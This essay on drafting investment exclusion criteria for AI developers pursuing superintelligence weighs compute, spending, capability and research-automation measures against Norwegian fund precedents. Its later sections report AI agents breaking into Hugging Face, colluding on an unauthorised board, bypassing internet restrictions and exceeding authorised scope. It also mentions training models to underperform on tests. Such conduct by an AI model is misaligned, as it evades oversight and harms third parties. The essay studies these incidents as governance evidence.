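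A developer can avoid the limit by stopping training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations. It can also let a model think for longer when it answers, which improves the answers without adding to training compute, or distil a large model by training a small one to imitate it. New York's original act covered distilled models on which a developer had spent at least $5 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended act omits this test. Under the European Commission's guidelines, whether a small distilled model counts as general-purpose depends partly on the compute behind the model it came from.

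Scher and colleagues try to make evasion harder by counting chips as well as operations. Their agreement would ban keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. On the same assumption about speed, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so the chip limit reinforces the limit on operations. But the agreement relies on intelligence agencies, inspections and control of the chip supply chain to enforce these limits, and a pension fund has none of these. A fund could still ask companies how many chips they own or rent.

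### Spending on AI development

Money is the most familiar unit, and auditors already check listed companies' accounts. An investor might exclude any company that spends more than, say, $5 billion a year developing general-purpose AI, or more than $100 million on compute for a single model.

New York's original act combined the 10^26 threshold with a requirement that compute costs exceed $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The 2026 amendment replaced the cost requirement with an annual revenue threshold of $500 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In July 2026, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues still attributed the $100 million test to New York in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, although the amended text doesn't contain it. An investor who ties a criterion to a statute should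 check its current text.

Revenue is much easier to verify than spending on AI, but less relevant. A laboratory with billions from private investors and nothing yet to sell has no revenue, so it is exempt from the heavier duties in all three states, even though it may well be the one most focused on building superintelligence. That may be acceptable to legislators who wanted to spare small firms the paperwork. But an investor concerned about superintelligence who used a revenue threshold would exclude companies that also sell useful products and miss a laboratory that works only on superintelligence.

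A test based on development spending would cover that laboratory, but company accounts usually don't show this spending. Listed American companies must report their total research and development costs but needn't list AI separately. A company that reports $30 billion might have spent $3 billion or $20 billion of it on frontier models. Capital spending figures, like Anthropic's computing contracts, don't show what the chips are for, and private companies publish even less.

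A spending limit would cover cloud companies that build for others unless the drafter excluded them, and it would miss developers that get more from each dollar. It also loosens faster than a compute limit. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year and a dollar buys 40 per cent more compute each year, the cost of that capability falls by a factor of 4.2 in one year and almost 18 in two. A $100 million limit would then permit work that would have cost nearly $1.8 billion two years earlier.

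A company can get around a spending criterion through ordinary accounting choices, such as renting chips instead of buying them, booking training as a cost of running a service, or having a partner pay in computing credits. In the EU, when the Commission is deciding whether to designate a model as a systemic risk and lacks data on its training compute, it can estimate the compute from the cost, time or energy of the training, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. An investor could likewise use spending to choose which companies to question about their compute.

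### Measured capability

A capability limit is the criterion most directly tied to what a model can do. Benchmark scores go out of date too quickly to define superintelligence, but a limit only needs to identify companies whose models have reached some level well below that.

The most suitable unit may be time. METR, the evaluator that examined Anthropic's internal data, publishes a "time horizon" for many models. This is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. An investor could set the limit at 160 hours, about a month of work. That figure is easy to understand, and the measure has no maximum score. But METR needs tasks long enough to test the model, and it has to pay people to do them to find out how long they take. In May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were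 unreliable with its current tasks, so a limit of 160 hours would be well beyond what it can measure for now.

Another option is to compare models with one another. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A criterion could cover any company whose best model scores within a set margin of the leading model on several independent tests. This limit would keep up with the technology without amendment. But if every developer stopped building new models tomorrow, the leaders would remain excluded because their old models would still be the best. A company that changed nothing could also drop off the list when a rival released a much better model.

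A relative limit would exclude only the leading developers. It could miss a company that has invented a better method but hasn't yet applied it at scale, and any company that doesn't release its best models. A developer could also train a model to do badly on a known test, or refuse to give evaluators access. Investors would then get most of their evidence from the developers most willing to allow outside testing, and could exclude those developers while keeping a secretive competitor in the portfolio.

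Developers already set their own capability thresholds, and the three state laws require large developers to publish a framework for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. If an investor excluded any company whose model had reached one of its own thresholds, a cautious company that set them low would be excluded sooner than a careless one that set them high.

### The share of AI research that AI does

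If the greatest danger is AI that improves itself, the most relevant measure is the share of AI research that AI already does. Two companies published figures or claims about this in September 2026.

In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic presents an index that estimates how much of its AI research and development its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimated share was under 1 per cent in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models to make the ratings.

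OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the research priorities. The claim also rests on OpenAI's own measurements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people still had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the company's agents completed successfully.

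OpenAI has described a kind of worker that a company either has or doesn't, whereas Anthropic has estimated a share of all its work, so the two claims can't show which company has automated more. The choice of unit also makes a large difference within one company. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026. Three months later, the index put Claude's share of research leadership at 26 per cent. A 50 per cent limit would therefore exclude Anthropic if it applied to code, but not if it applied to research leadership.

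Suppose a laboratory completes 1,000 research tasks in a month. AI leads 900 that would each have taken a person one hour, and people lead the other 100, which take 100 hours each. AI has led 90 per cent of the tasks but only about 8 per cent of the work measured in human hours. A criterion of "more than half of AI research" that didn't specify tasks or hours would let the company choose the measure, and so decide whether the criterion applied to it.

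A drafter who specifies human hours would still have to define "lead". If an AI system proposes an experiment, runs it and writes up the results, and a researcher approves the plan in thirty seconds, the company could record the task as led by a human. An auditor who saw the records might disagree, but an investor wouldn't see them. A company could avoid the limit most simply by publishing nothing, since no law in the table above requires it to calculate the share.

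This makes research automation the most relevant of the four proxies but currently the hardest to audit. It would be much more useful if regulators or an industry body defined a common unit and required every large developer to report in it.

### What regulators could tell an investor

California's legislators seem to have seen that checking from outside is difficult. The Department of Technology must consider "external verifiability" in its yearly review of the definitions, aiming to let people other than the developer verify who is covered. It must also aim for simple definitions that a developer can apply before training begins. These are good instructions for drafting an investment criterion, though the law doesn't require developers to publish the number that would make its own definition verifiable.

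An investor may not need to know a company's training compute. New York's act requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement doesn't give the company's training compute, but a company that files one in effect admits that it has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations and that it earned over $500 million in the previous year. Illinois will require a similar filing from January 2027. An investor could therefore exclude any company "required to register as a large frontier developer". The company's own lawyers would then do most of the assessment, and they would have a strong reason to get it right because New York can act against a company that files false information.

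The Norwegian fund could also use the EU's list of models with systemic risk, which Article 52 of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish. Two assessors using the same list would reach the same result, which they could not do using their own estimates of compute.

Such a criterion would cover a company that builds on its own frontier model but not one that only licenses another company's, because New York's act doesn't count companies that merely use or host others' models as frontier developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). A developer that stayed out of New York, Illinois and Europe would escape it, as would one just under the revenue limit, at least in the American states. Like any product rule, it wouldn't distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

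In all three states, large developers must send officials a regular summary, usually quarterly, of the risks they have found in using their models internally. These summaries would probably contain more about research automation than anything the companies publish, but the states exempt them from public records laws. Developers may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, as long as they describe what kind of information they removed and why.

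### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Illinois will be the first state to require an independent audit. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year. The Illinois General Assembly included several protections in the text:

- neither party may have a financial interest in the other;
- the developer can't make payment depend on the result;
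- the auditor gets unredacted versions of the published documents and other materials it reasonably needs;
- the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

Levi and colleagues note that if a developer fails to have the audit done, the state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A company with revenue in the tens of billions would probably lose more money from the embarrassment than from these penalties.

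The auditor will check whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, including the duty to follow its own safety framework, and will assess its internal controls. Because the developer writes the framework, a company that promises little can pass easily. The auditor's report doesn't have to state how much compute the company used, how much it spent or how much of its research was led by AI. An investor could use the report to see whether a company keeps its promises, which is more useful for a criterion based on conduct than for a limit on compute.

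Investors could ask for a separate engagement in which an accountant checks a statement by the developer against computing logs and chip invoices. The developer could state, for example, that it had trained no model with more than 10^26 operations during the year, including those used to generate synthetic data. This could meet the standard for assurance engagements fairly easily, because the quantity is definite and the evidence exists. But the developer would have to agree to the engagement, and it would have no reason to agree if it had exceeded the limit.

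California has focused on who may audit. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, the state will open a register of AI auditors in 2027, and from 2029 only registered auditors may audit compliance with state law. They may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. They must also describe each audit's limitations. A second law creates a voluntary, more demanding credential for "independent verification organisations". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill that created the register, said "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

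Neither law requires developers to get an audit, although an audit may help a company if someone sues it over harm from its AI. Mondaq advises investors to ask whether a company has commissioned an audit, under what framework, and what it did about the findings. The registration rule presumably wouldn't apply to an audit against an investor's own compute criterion, because that criterion isn't state law. The register would still be a convenient place to find an auditor with the right independence rules.

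Yearly audits may also be too slow. If AI's share of research can rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months, an auditor who visits once a year could miss most of the change. Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a developer with continuing access to its models and records, so they could notice the change as it happens. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. In September 2026, California's governor ordered officials to recommend by 16 November whether verification organisations should have staff inside frontier laboratories.

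An embedded evaluator could check all four proxies, including the ones that outsiders can hardly estimate. But voluntary access depends on the company's permission, and the evaluator's findings are useful to an investor only if they are published. Anthropic, for example, redacted much of METR's report. Evaluators could publish only whether a company is above or below each agreed limit, which would give investors enough to decide on exclusion while revealing little that helps competitors.

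### Why commercial ratings would probably disagree

Most investors will buy data from commercial providers that rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters, rather than inspect laboratories themselves. These providers would soon offer a criterion for AI, and their record gives some idea of how consistently they would apply it.

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ESG ratings of six prominent agencies. The correlations between agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean no relationship. Two funds that bought ratings from different agencies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the same company was responsible.

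Berg and colleagues then sorted the indicators into common categories to find out why the agencies disagreed. Differences in measurement, where agencies used different indicators for the same thing, accounted for 56 per cent of the divergence. One agency might judge a company's treatment of workers by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits. Differences in scope, or which subjects an agency included, accounted for 38 per cent, and differences in the weights given to each subject accounted for 6 per cent. The study also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall view of a company influenced its marks in particular categories.

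Ratings of AI companies could diverge in the same ways. Asked to rate companies on "exposure to superintelligence", one provider might include chip makers while another looked only at model developers, which is a difference of scope. Two providers that both measured training compute could differ by a factor of four, as in the example above, if they made different assumptions about how long a company's chips had been running. Because of the rater effect, a provider might give a developer with a good reputation for safety the benefit of the doubt on a quantity unrelated to safety.

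The comparison is limited because Berg and colleagues studied broad ratings built from many indicators, whereas an exclusion rule depends on a single question. Providers presumably agree much more about which companies make cigarettes. They could apply an AI criterion almost as consistently if it depended on whether a company appears on an official register, or whether an accountant has confirmed that its compute is below a limit. A criterion based on a provider's own estimate or an overall score would be subject to the largest source of disagreement in the study.

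A drafter can address both of the main causes. Naming the activity in the rule settles most of its scope, and specifying the unit, the method and the acceptable evidence settles much of the measurement. Before adopting the rule, an investor could test it cheaply by giving two providers the same draft and fifty companies, then comparing their exclusion lists. If each provider excluded eight companies and only four were on both lists, the draft would need more work.

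## Could a conduct-based criterion cover dangerous AI development?

Limits on compute or spending apply equally to careful and reckless developers, while conduct-based criteria could distinguish between them. Norway's fund already has eight such criteria, and two of them, the human rights criterion and the residual clause, are broad enough to try on AI developers. The criterion on greenhouse gas emissions could at most cover those from an AI developer's data centres, but the way the Council on Ethics has applied it is probably the best guide to how a new criterion on AI could work.

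### Human rights: the Cognyte case

Cognyte is an Israeli company that sells surveillance software, mostly to governments, and trains its customers to use it. In June 2022 the Council on Ethics recommended excluding it because its products might be helping states to abduct and torture people. According to the Council's *Recommendation to exclude Cognyte Software Ltd from investment* (2022), exclusion requires a link between a company's operations and the abuse. The company must also have actively contributed to the abuse, or known about it and done nothing to prevent it.

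The industry works in secret, so most of the evidence came from outsiders. Amnesty International claimed to have seen documents showing that a telecommunications company paid, at the request of the authorities in South Sudan, at least $762,236 to Verint, which Cognyte belonged to until 2021. A source told the newspaper Haaretz that someone in Azerbaijan had asked him how to discover people's "sexual inclinations" through Facebook. Meta reported in December 2021 that it had deleted about 100 accounts Cognyte had created, and that the surveillance had targeted journalists and politicians.

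Cognyte answered that its products were lawful, that they prevented crime and terrorism, and that it could not fully guard against misuse. The Council on Ethics held that a product could have a good purpose and still enable serious abuse. It had asked how Cognyte would avoid such abuse in future and received "only superficial answers". Norges Bank considered other measures, found them unsuitable and excluded the company in December 2022, as Chief Investment Officer's *Norway’s Pension Fund Global Excludes 3 Firms Over Human Rights Violations* reports.

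By the same reasoning, an AI developer's promise to benefit humanity would be no defence. A laboratory also could not escape its record by moving into a new company, because the Council counted Verint's conduct against Cognyte, which had taken over Verint's surveillance customers. The Council took no position when UN experts called for a moratorium on sales of surveillance technology, so it could presumably exclude an AI developer without endorsing a ban on superintelligence. Norway also managed without a special criterion for surveillance. The Mestad Committee only said the technology deserved attention, according to Manifest's *Norway’s oil fund needs to “catch up” with ethical norms*.

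A developer that adapted its model for a secret police force with a record of torture would closely resemble Cognyte. Military use is a harder case. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report of a possible link between Anthropic's technology and a missile strike on a school in Iran that killed around 120 girls. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, said he didn't know how the system had been used, but that even such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines, because a human made the final decision. If the Council investigated, it would probably apply the criterion on individuals' rights in war. It would ask what Anthropic could have foreseen and what it did to prevent misuse, so Amodei's not knowing how the system was used might be a weak defence.

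Such cases concern what customers do with today's models. If a developer lost control of a superintelligence, no customer would be committing the abuse, and Amnesty would have no victims to interview beforehand. Researchers can still reasonably study the likely effects on human rights. Norway's technology board and its national human rights institution examined scenarios in which companies, states, a global body or nobody controls superintelligence (Teknologirådet and NIM, 2025). Cecilie Hellestveit, one of the project's leaders, had signed the Cognyte recommendation as a member of the Council.

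### The residual clause: oil off Western Sahara

Kosmos Energy and Cairn Energy were looking for oil off Western Sahara under an agreement with Morocco, which controlled most of the territory although no state then recognised its sovereignty there. Kosmos had drilled a test well, but neither company had produced any oil. In February 2016 the Council on Ethics recommended excluding both for contributing to "particularly serious violations of fundamental ethical norms". The deciding questions in its *Recommendation to exclude Kosmos Energy Ltd. and Cairn Energy Plc* (2016) were whether the exploration followed the wishes and interests of the local people, and whether it helped to keep the conflict unresolved.

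Kosmos produced a joint declaration with the Moroccan authorities and a study of its social impact. But it had not consulted Polisario, which the UN recognises as the representative of the territory's people and which publicly opposed the drilling, so the Council on Ethics gave the documents little weight. The Council declined to rule on whether the exploration was legal and considered only whether it was grossly unethical.

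The companies' most interesting argument was that they were only exploring. They had removed nothing from the area, might find nothing, and might choose not to produce whatever they found. The Council did not distinguish exploration from production, because the aim of exploration was "undoubtedly exploitation". An AI developer that claimed to be doing only research, or not to have decided whether to release the result, could expect the same answer. The Council could therefore judge work on a product that does not exist yet by its intended result. But the intended result of a large training run is less clear than that of a test well, since the run might lead only to a better chatbot.

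Norges Bank excluded Kosmos Energy and Cairn in 2016. Kosmos objected in *Kosmos Engages with the Norwegian Council on Ethics Regarding Western Sahara* (2016) that the Council had failed to explain its ethical case and had misread the law. After both companies ended their activities in Western Sahara, the Council issued its *Recommendation to revoke the exclusion of Kosmos Energy Inc. and Cairn* in May 2018. A developer excluded for pursuing superintelligence could presumably also be readmitted if it stopped.

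Someone could build a similar case against AI developers on the grounds that superintelligence would affect everyone and the public has not consented to it. But Western Sahara had a recognised representative who had refused consent, and the UN Charter supported the requirement to ask for it. A 2003 report that laid the basis for the guidelines had also named oil exploration off the territory's coast as a reason for restraint. Most of the companies that the Council on Ethics lists under the clause, in *Other particular serious violation of fundamental ethical norms*, did business in Western Sahara. In practice, the clause has been used less freely than its wording allows. An AI case would have no treaty or similar warning in the background papers to support it, and humanity has no recognised representative except governments, many of which want the technology.

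### Greenhouse gases: the nearest model

Cenovus Energy is a Canadian company that extracts oil from oil sands, a mixture so thick that the company has to heat it with steam before pumping it out. This was legal, and Cenovus sold an ordinary product. The Council wanted to exclude it because producing each barrel released far more greenhouse gas than most competitors' production did. The Council on Ethics' *Recommendation to exclude Cenovus Energy Inc from investment* (2019) considers four matters:

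- the company's total emissions from the relevant kind of production;
- its emissions per unit produced, compared with other producers of similar goods;
- its plans to bring emissions down to a level close to that of its peers;
- the strictness of the climate regulations it operates under.

Under the ministry's guidance, a company's emissions cannot be unacceptable in themselves if it complies with the law and is subject to a strict regime such as the EU's emissions trading scheme. Alberta had no comparable cap, and companies like Cenovus paid a carbon price of at most €3.40 a tonne, compared with at least €15 for oil producers under the EU scheme. Cenovus planned to cut its emissions per unit by 33 per cent between 2016 and 2026, but the Council did not think this was enough. It gave more weight to plans with documented investments than to general goals.

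The first recommendation to exclude companies under the criterion dates from May 2017, but the wording was so ambiguous that Norges Bank waited for the ministry to clarify it. The bank first used the criterion in May 2020, when it announced the exclusion of Cenovus and three other oil sands producers (*Government Pension Fund Global*, 2020). A new conduct criterion for AI might easily take as long to apply, and AI could change a lot in those three years.

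The emissions rule is still the nearest model for AI because the Council can apply it to a lawful business without having to find an abusive customer or an identifiable victim. It also assesses conduct by degree, and a company can improve its conduct. The Council considered only the emissions from producing oil, not those from burning it, because other people burn it. An AI criterion could similarly judge how a company develops its models and leave misuse by customers to the human rights criterion.

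The Council on Ethics interprets the rule's phrase "on an aggregate company level" more narrowly than it sounds. It examines all of a company's oil production and ignores its other businesses. Applied to Alphabet, this approach would cover all of its frontier AI development but not its maps or advertising. The size of Alphabet's advertising business therefore would not help it avoid exclusion for dangerous AI development, whereas copper mining could help a coal company stay below a percentage limit on coal.

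| What the Council considers for oil | Possible equivalent for AI | What outsiders can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Total emissions from oil production | Scale of frontier development | Roughly, from registrations and compute estimates |
| Emissions per unit, compared with peers | Safety practices, compared with peers | Partly, from published policies and outside evaluations |
| Funded plans for cutting emissions | Funded safety plans with dates | Little, because companies rarely publish such budgets |
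| Strictness of climate regulation | Whether a regulator can stop an unsafe training run | Easily, from the law |

Whether a company passes can depend on which peers it is compared with. Cenovus protested that it already emitted much less than similar companies, presumably meaning other oil sands producers, but the Council compared it with the whole oil industry. If an investor compared AI developers only with one another, the best of them would pass even if all were reckless, whereas all might fail if compared with nuclear power stations or airlines, which have to satisfy regulators before they operate.

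### Where the comparison with emissions fails

Emissions are easier to measure than the danger of losing control of AI, but the Council on Ethics still had to rely on models and estimates because of what it called an "almost complete absence" of metered data. Cenovus's own figures implied about 360 kilograms of emissions per tonne of oil, compared with a world average of 151 and a European average of 98. The planned cut of 33 per cent would reduce this to about 240, or 1.6 times the world average. Yet the Council wrote that Cenovus would still emit more than twice the average, perhaps because it used a different estimate.

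Cenovus called the data "outdated and incorrect" in a reply that BOE Report published as *Canada targeted (yet again) as a scapegoat for global climate change challenge* (2020). It had some reason to complain, because the Council hadn't shown it the updated draft. But the dispute was about how far Cenovus's emissions were above the average. In the studies the Council cited, the extra emissions from oil sands ranged from 56 to 156 per cent, so even the lowest estimate supported the Council's conclusion.

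No comparable range exists for the probability that a particular developer will lose control of a superintelligence. Teknologirådet and NIM describe a debate that runs from warnings of an existential threat to the view that AI is a normal technology that will spread slowly, with clear conflicts of interest among the participants. They cite a 2024 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined estimate was a 10 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at most tasks by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. These estimates cover capability, but not whether anyone would lose control of the machines or which company would be responsible.

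The harm from AI development also may not fall in proportion to a developer's precautions. An oil company that halves its emissions halves its production's contribution to warming, but if an AI developer fixes half of its security weaknesses, a model may still escape through the rest. An assessor can therefore rank developers by their precautions without knowing how much safer the best one is.

### How close must the company be to the harm?

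Under the Mestad Committee's test, a company contributes to a violation if it causes, facilitates or encourages it. In cases involving war, the Council on Ethics also considers how important the company's products were in making the violation possible, and whether the company adapted them for the conflict.

Closeness would hardly be in doubt for a developer that lost control of its own model. Its suppliers are further away. Selling ordinary chips to thousands of customers is like selling trucks in a country at war, but designing a data centre around one laboratory's largest training run is closer to supplying specially adapted equipment. Part-owners can be close too. Cairn held only 20 per cent of the licence off Western Sahara and didn't operate it, but the Council treated it like Kosmos because both had joined a venture with a single objective.

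It is harder to say whether a company can be excluded for a risk alone, without a past violation. The wording allows it. The Council on Ethics wrote in the Cognyte case that violations must be ongoing "or there must be an unacceptable risk" of them in future. Yet in each of the three cases above, the company was already doing something the Council objected to, and the Council forecast only that it would continue. With Cenovus, the Council required it to be probable that the company already exceeded the threshold and would keep doing so for a reasonable time.

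Cases about clearing tropical rainforest are a better precedent. Companies that clear rainforest often promise to restore it later, but scientists are unsure whether that works. When the forest is valuable and the damage could be large or long-lasting, the Council on Ethics applies the precautionary principle and may find an unacceptable risk even if the authorities have approved the project. The same reasoning could apply to AI, since the possible damage is permanent and the remedy is unproven. However, forest cases are easier to assess, because the Council can use satellite images to monitor the clearing and knows what will be lost.

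Precaution could also make the criterion too broad. If the worst outcome is the death of all 8 billion people, a developer with a one in 1,000 chance of causing it would be responsible for 8 million expected deaths, and one with a one in a million chance would be responsible for 8,000. An assessor who reasoned this way would have to exclude every frontier developer, however careful, unless its risk was almost zero. The criterion would then be a product rule. To remain a conduct rule, it has to specify failings that some developers could avoid.

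### Grading developers on safety

The best-known attempt to compare developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose latest edition dates from July. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, seven researchers and governance experts used public data and information from the companies. They graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using the American scale where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. The table omits the risk assessment, current harms and governance domains.

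| Company | Overall grade (score) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
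| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

An investor could exclude every company with an F. This rule would have excluded no companies on the previous edition's grades, from the winter of 2025, and three in July. Small differences in score would also matter. OpenAI missed a C+, which starts at 2.3, by 0.02. If the score is a plain average of seven reviewers' marks, one reviewer could have closed that gap by raising a mark by 0.14, less than half the distance between neighbouring grades.

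The index also rewards openness. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and the four companies that NDTV lists as not answering the survey took the last four places. A low grade might therefore mean bad practice or merely little evidence. Penalizing silence isn't necessarily unfair, since the Council may also count it against a company. Mistral, which lets anyone download and modify its models, objected that the framework didn't suit its approach. Companies could also object that the Future of Life Institute campaigns against superintelligence, although outside experts give the grades. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

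The index is therefore better for choosing which companies to investigate for exclusion. The decision to exclude a company requires indicators that refer to particular acts.

### Safety frameworks and broken promises

The easiest indicator to check is whether a developer has published a safety framework, a document that describes the dangers the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. California, New York and Illinois already require large developers to publish one, so the indicator will soon do little to tell developers apart. The Cognyte case also shows that a company can have a code of conduct and still warrant exclusion.

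Compliance with the framework is more informative, but companies can rewrite their frameworks. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If an auditor compared Anthropic's conduct only with its current policy, the company could pass more easily after the change. Anthropic can argue that pausing alone would hand the lead to a less careful developer, but every other developer can make the same argument.

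A criterion could instead count weakening a promise as misconduct, but a company that had never promised to pause would then be safer from exclusion than Anthropic. Comparing companies wouldn't help much either. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The investor would need a fixed minimum standard of its own, such as a requirement to stop a training run when the company can't contain the model.

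Independent evaluation is a stronger indicator if the evaluator chooses the tests and can publish the results without the developer's approval. Otherwise, the developer could hire an undemanding evaluator or withhold a bad report. If the developer disclosed the contract, an assessor could check both conditions without judging whether the model is safe.

### Incidents and what companies do about them

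An incident gives an assessor evidence closer to the kind the Council usually uses. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, but OpenAI established only on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR's separate *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

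The Council would have a documented incident with known dates and an identified victim. It could ask why the isolation failed and why OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to recognise its own agents. But it would also have to decide which norm OpenAI had violated, and the residual clause requires a "particularly serious" violation. Breaking into another company's computers is serious, but it is hard to treat as comparable to torture or the destruction of a rainforest. The incident would probably fall short of the existing threshold unless the Council treated it as evidence of a much larger future harm.

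OpenAI's response counts partly in its favour. It published its report in August, let outsiders investigate, and paused some of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. But on 20 September, an agent in another training run got around a restriction on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then announced a broader pause. It also shelved the October release of a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

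On this evidence, observation seems more suitable than exclusion. OpenAI's pauses are at least as concrete a sign of improvement as the personnel changes at Toronto-Dominion Bank, a company the Council proposed putting under observation. The second escape weakens the case for leniency, because after July OpenAI had good reason to expect another. If escapes continued after OpenAI had promised repairs several times, an assessor could reasonably conclude that the risk had become unacceptable.

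A conduct-based criterion should cover companies that conceal a serious incident, or that resume the same activity without fixing the known cause. Counting incidents would penalize companies that look for and report them. Assessors would still disagree about what counts as "serious" and "fixing", but they would be judging an event with logs and witnesses, which is much closer to the Council's normal work than estimating the chance of human extinction.

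### Would a conduct rule approve of careful racing?

People who want nobody to build superintelligence can object that such a rule permits building it carefully. A company that passed could advertise the fact. The index supports this objection because no developer scored above D+ for existential safety, and the report called the industry's efforts there "entirely inadequate", according to NDTV. For someone who believes no present method could control a superintelligence, a well-run project may be worse than a badly run one because it is more likely to succeed.

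The usual reply is that an exclusion rule sets a minimum standard and doesn't endorse everyone who meets it. Norway's fund excluded four oil sands producers without declaring that other oil companies are harmless. A rule against carelessness is also easier to defend to a parliament, or to pension savers, who disagree about superintelligence. People who expect it to cure cancer and people who expect it to kill everyone can both object to a company that conceals a break-in by its AI agents. The fund could keep its shares in developers that behave better, and the others would have a reason to reform.

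This makes carelessness the more defensible ground for exclusion, but a rule based on it would exclude no one if every developer published its incidents, repaired its containment and continued towards superintelligence at full speed. An investor who finds that outcome unacceptable also needs a product rule. Norway has used both kinds of rule for fossil fuels. It excludes coal companies above fixed limits however cleanly they operate, but oil producers only when their emissions are far worse than their competitors'.

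## How would draft criteria sort today's companies?

Applying a draft criterion to real companies is a good way to find its faults. The three clauses below are illustrations, not proposals. Clause A concerns a company's aim, clause B its measurable activities and clause C its conduct.

- Clause A (illustration): The fund shall not invest in companies that develop AI intended to exceed humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.
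- Clause B (illustration): The fund shall not invest in companies that, themselves or through entities they control, train a model with more than 10^26 operations and use AI to lead at least 25 per cent of their AI research.
- Clause C (illustration): The fund may exclude a company if there is an unacceptable risk that it contributes to loss of human control over AI. At least one of these failures must support the finding: it resumed work after its AI escaped its safeguards, without fixing the known cause; it released its most capable model without testing by an independent evaluator who chose the tests and could publish the results; or it concealed a serious incident.

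The compute limit in clause B comes from the American state laws. The 25 per cent limit is arbitrary, but it is just below the 26 per cent that Anthropic published for August 2026, so the clause can be tested on at least one company.

### Which of the developers can an investor own?

Of the ten companies tested here, eight have listed shares. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and Alibaba went public years ago. SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Rebrands To SpaceXAI, Unveils New Logo* (2026). SpaceX listed in June. Anthropic listed on 19 November, and its shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

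OpenAI and the French developer Mistral are still private. OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June but said it might wait because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (Eadicicco and Duffy, *OpenAI files for IPO*, 2026). It now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026). A fund that buys only listed shares has no OpenAI shares to sell, but the Norwegian criteria also apply to bonds, which a private company can issue.

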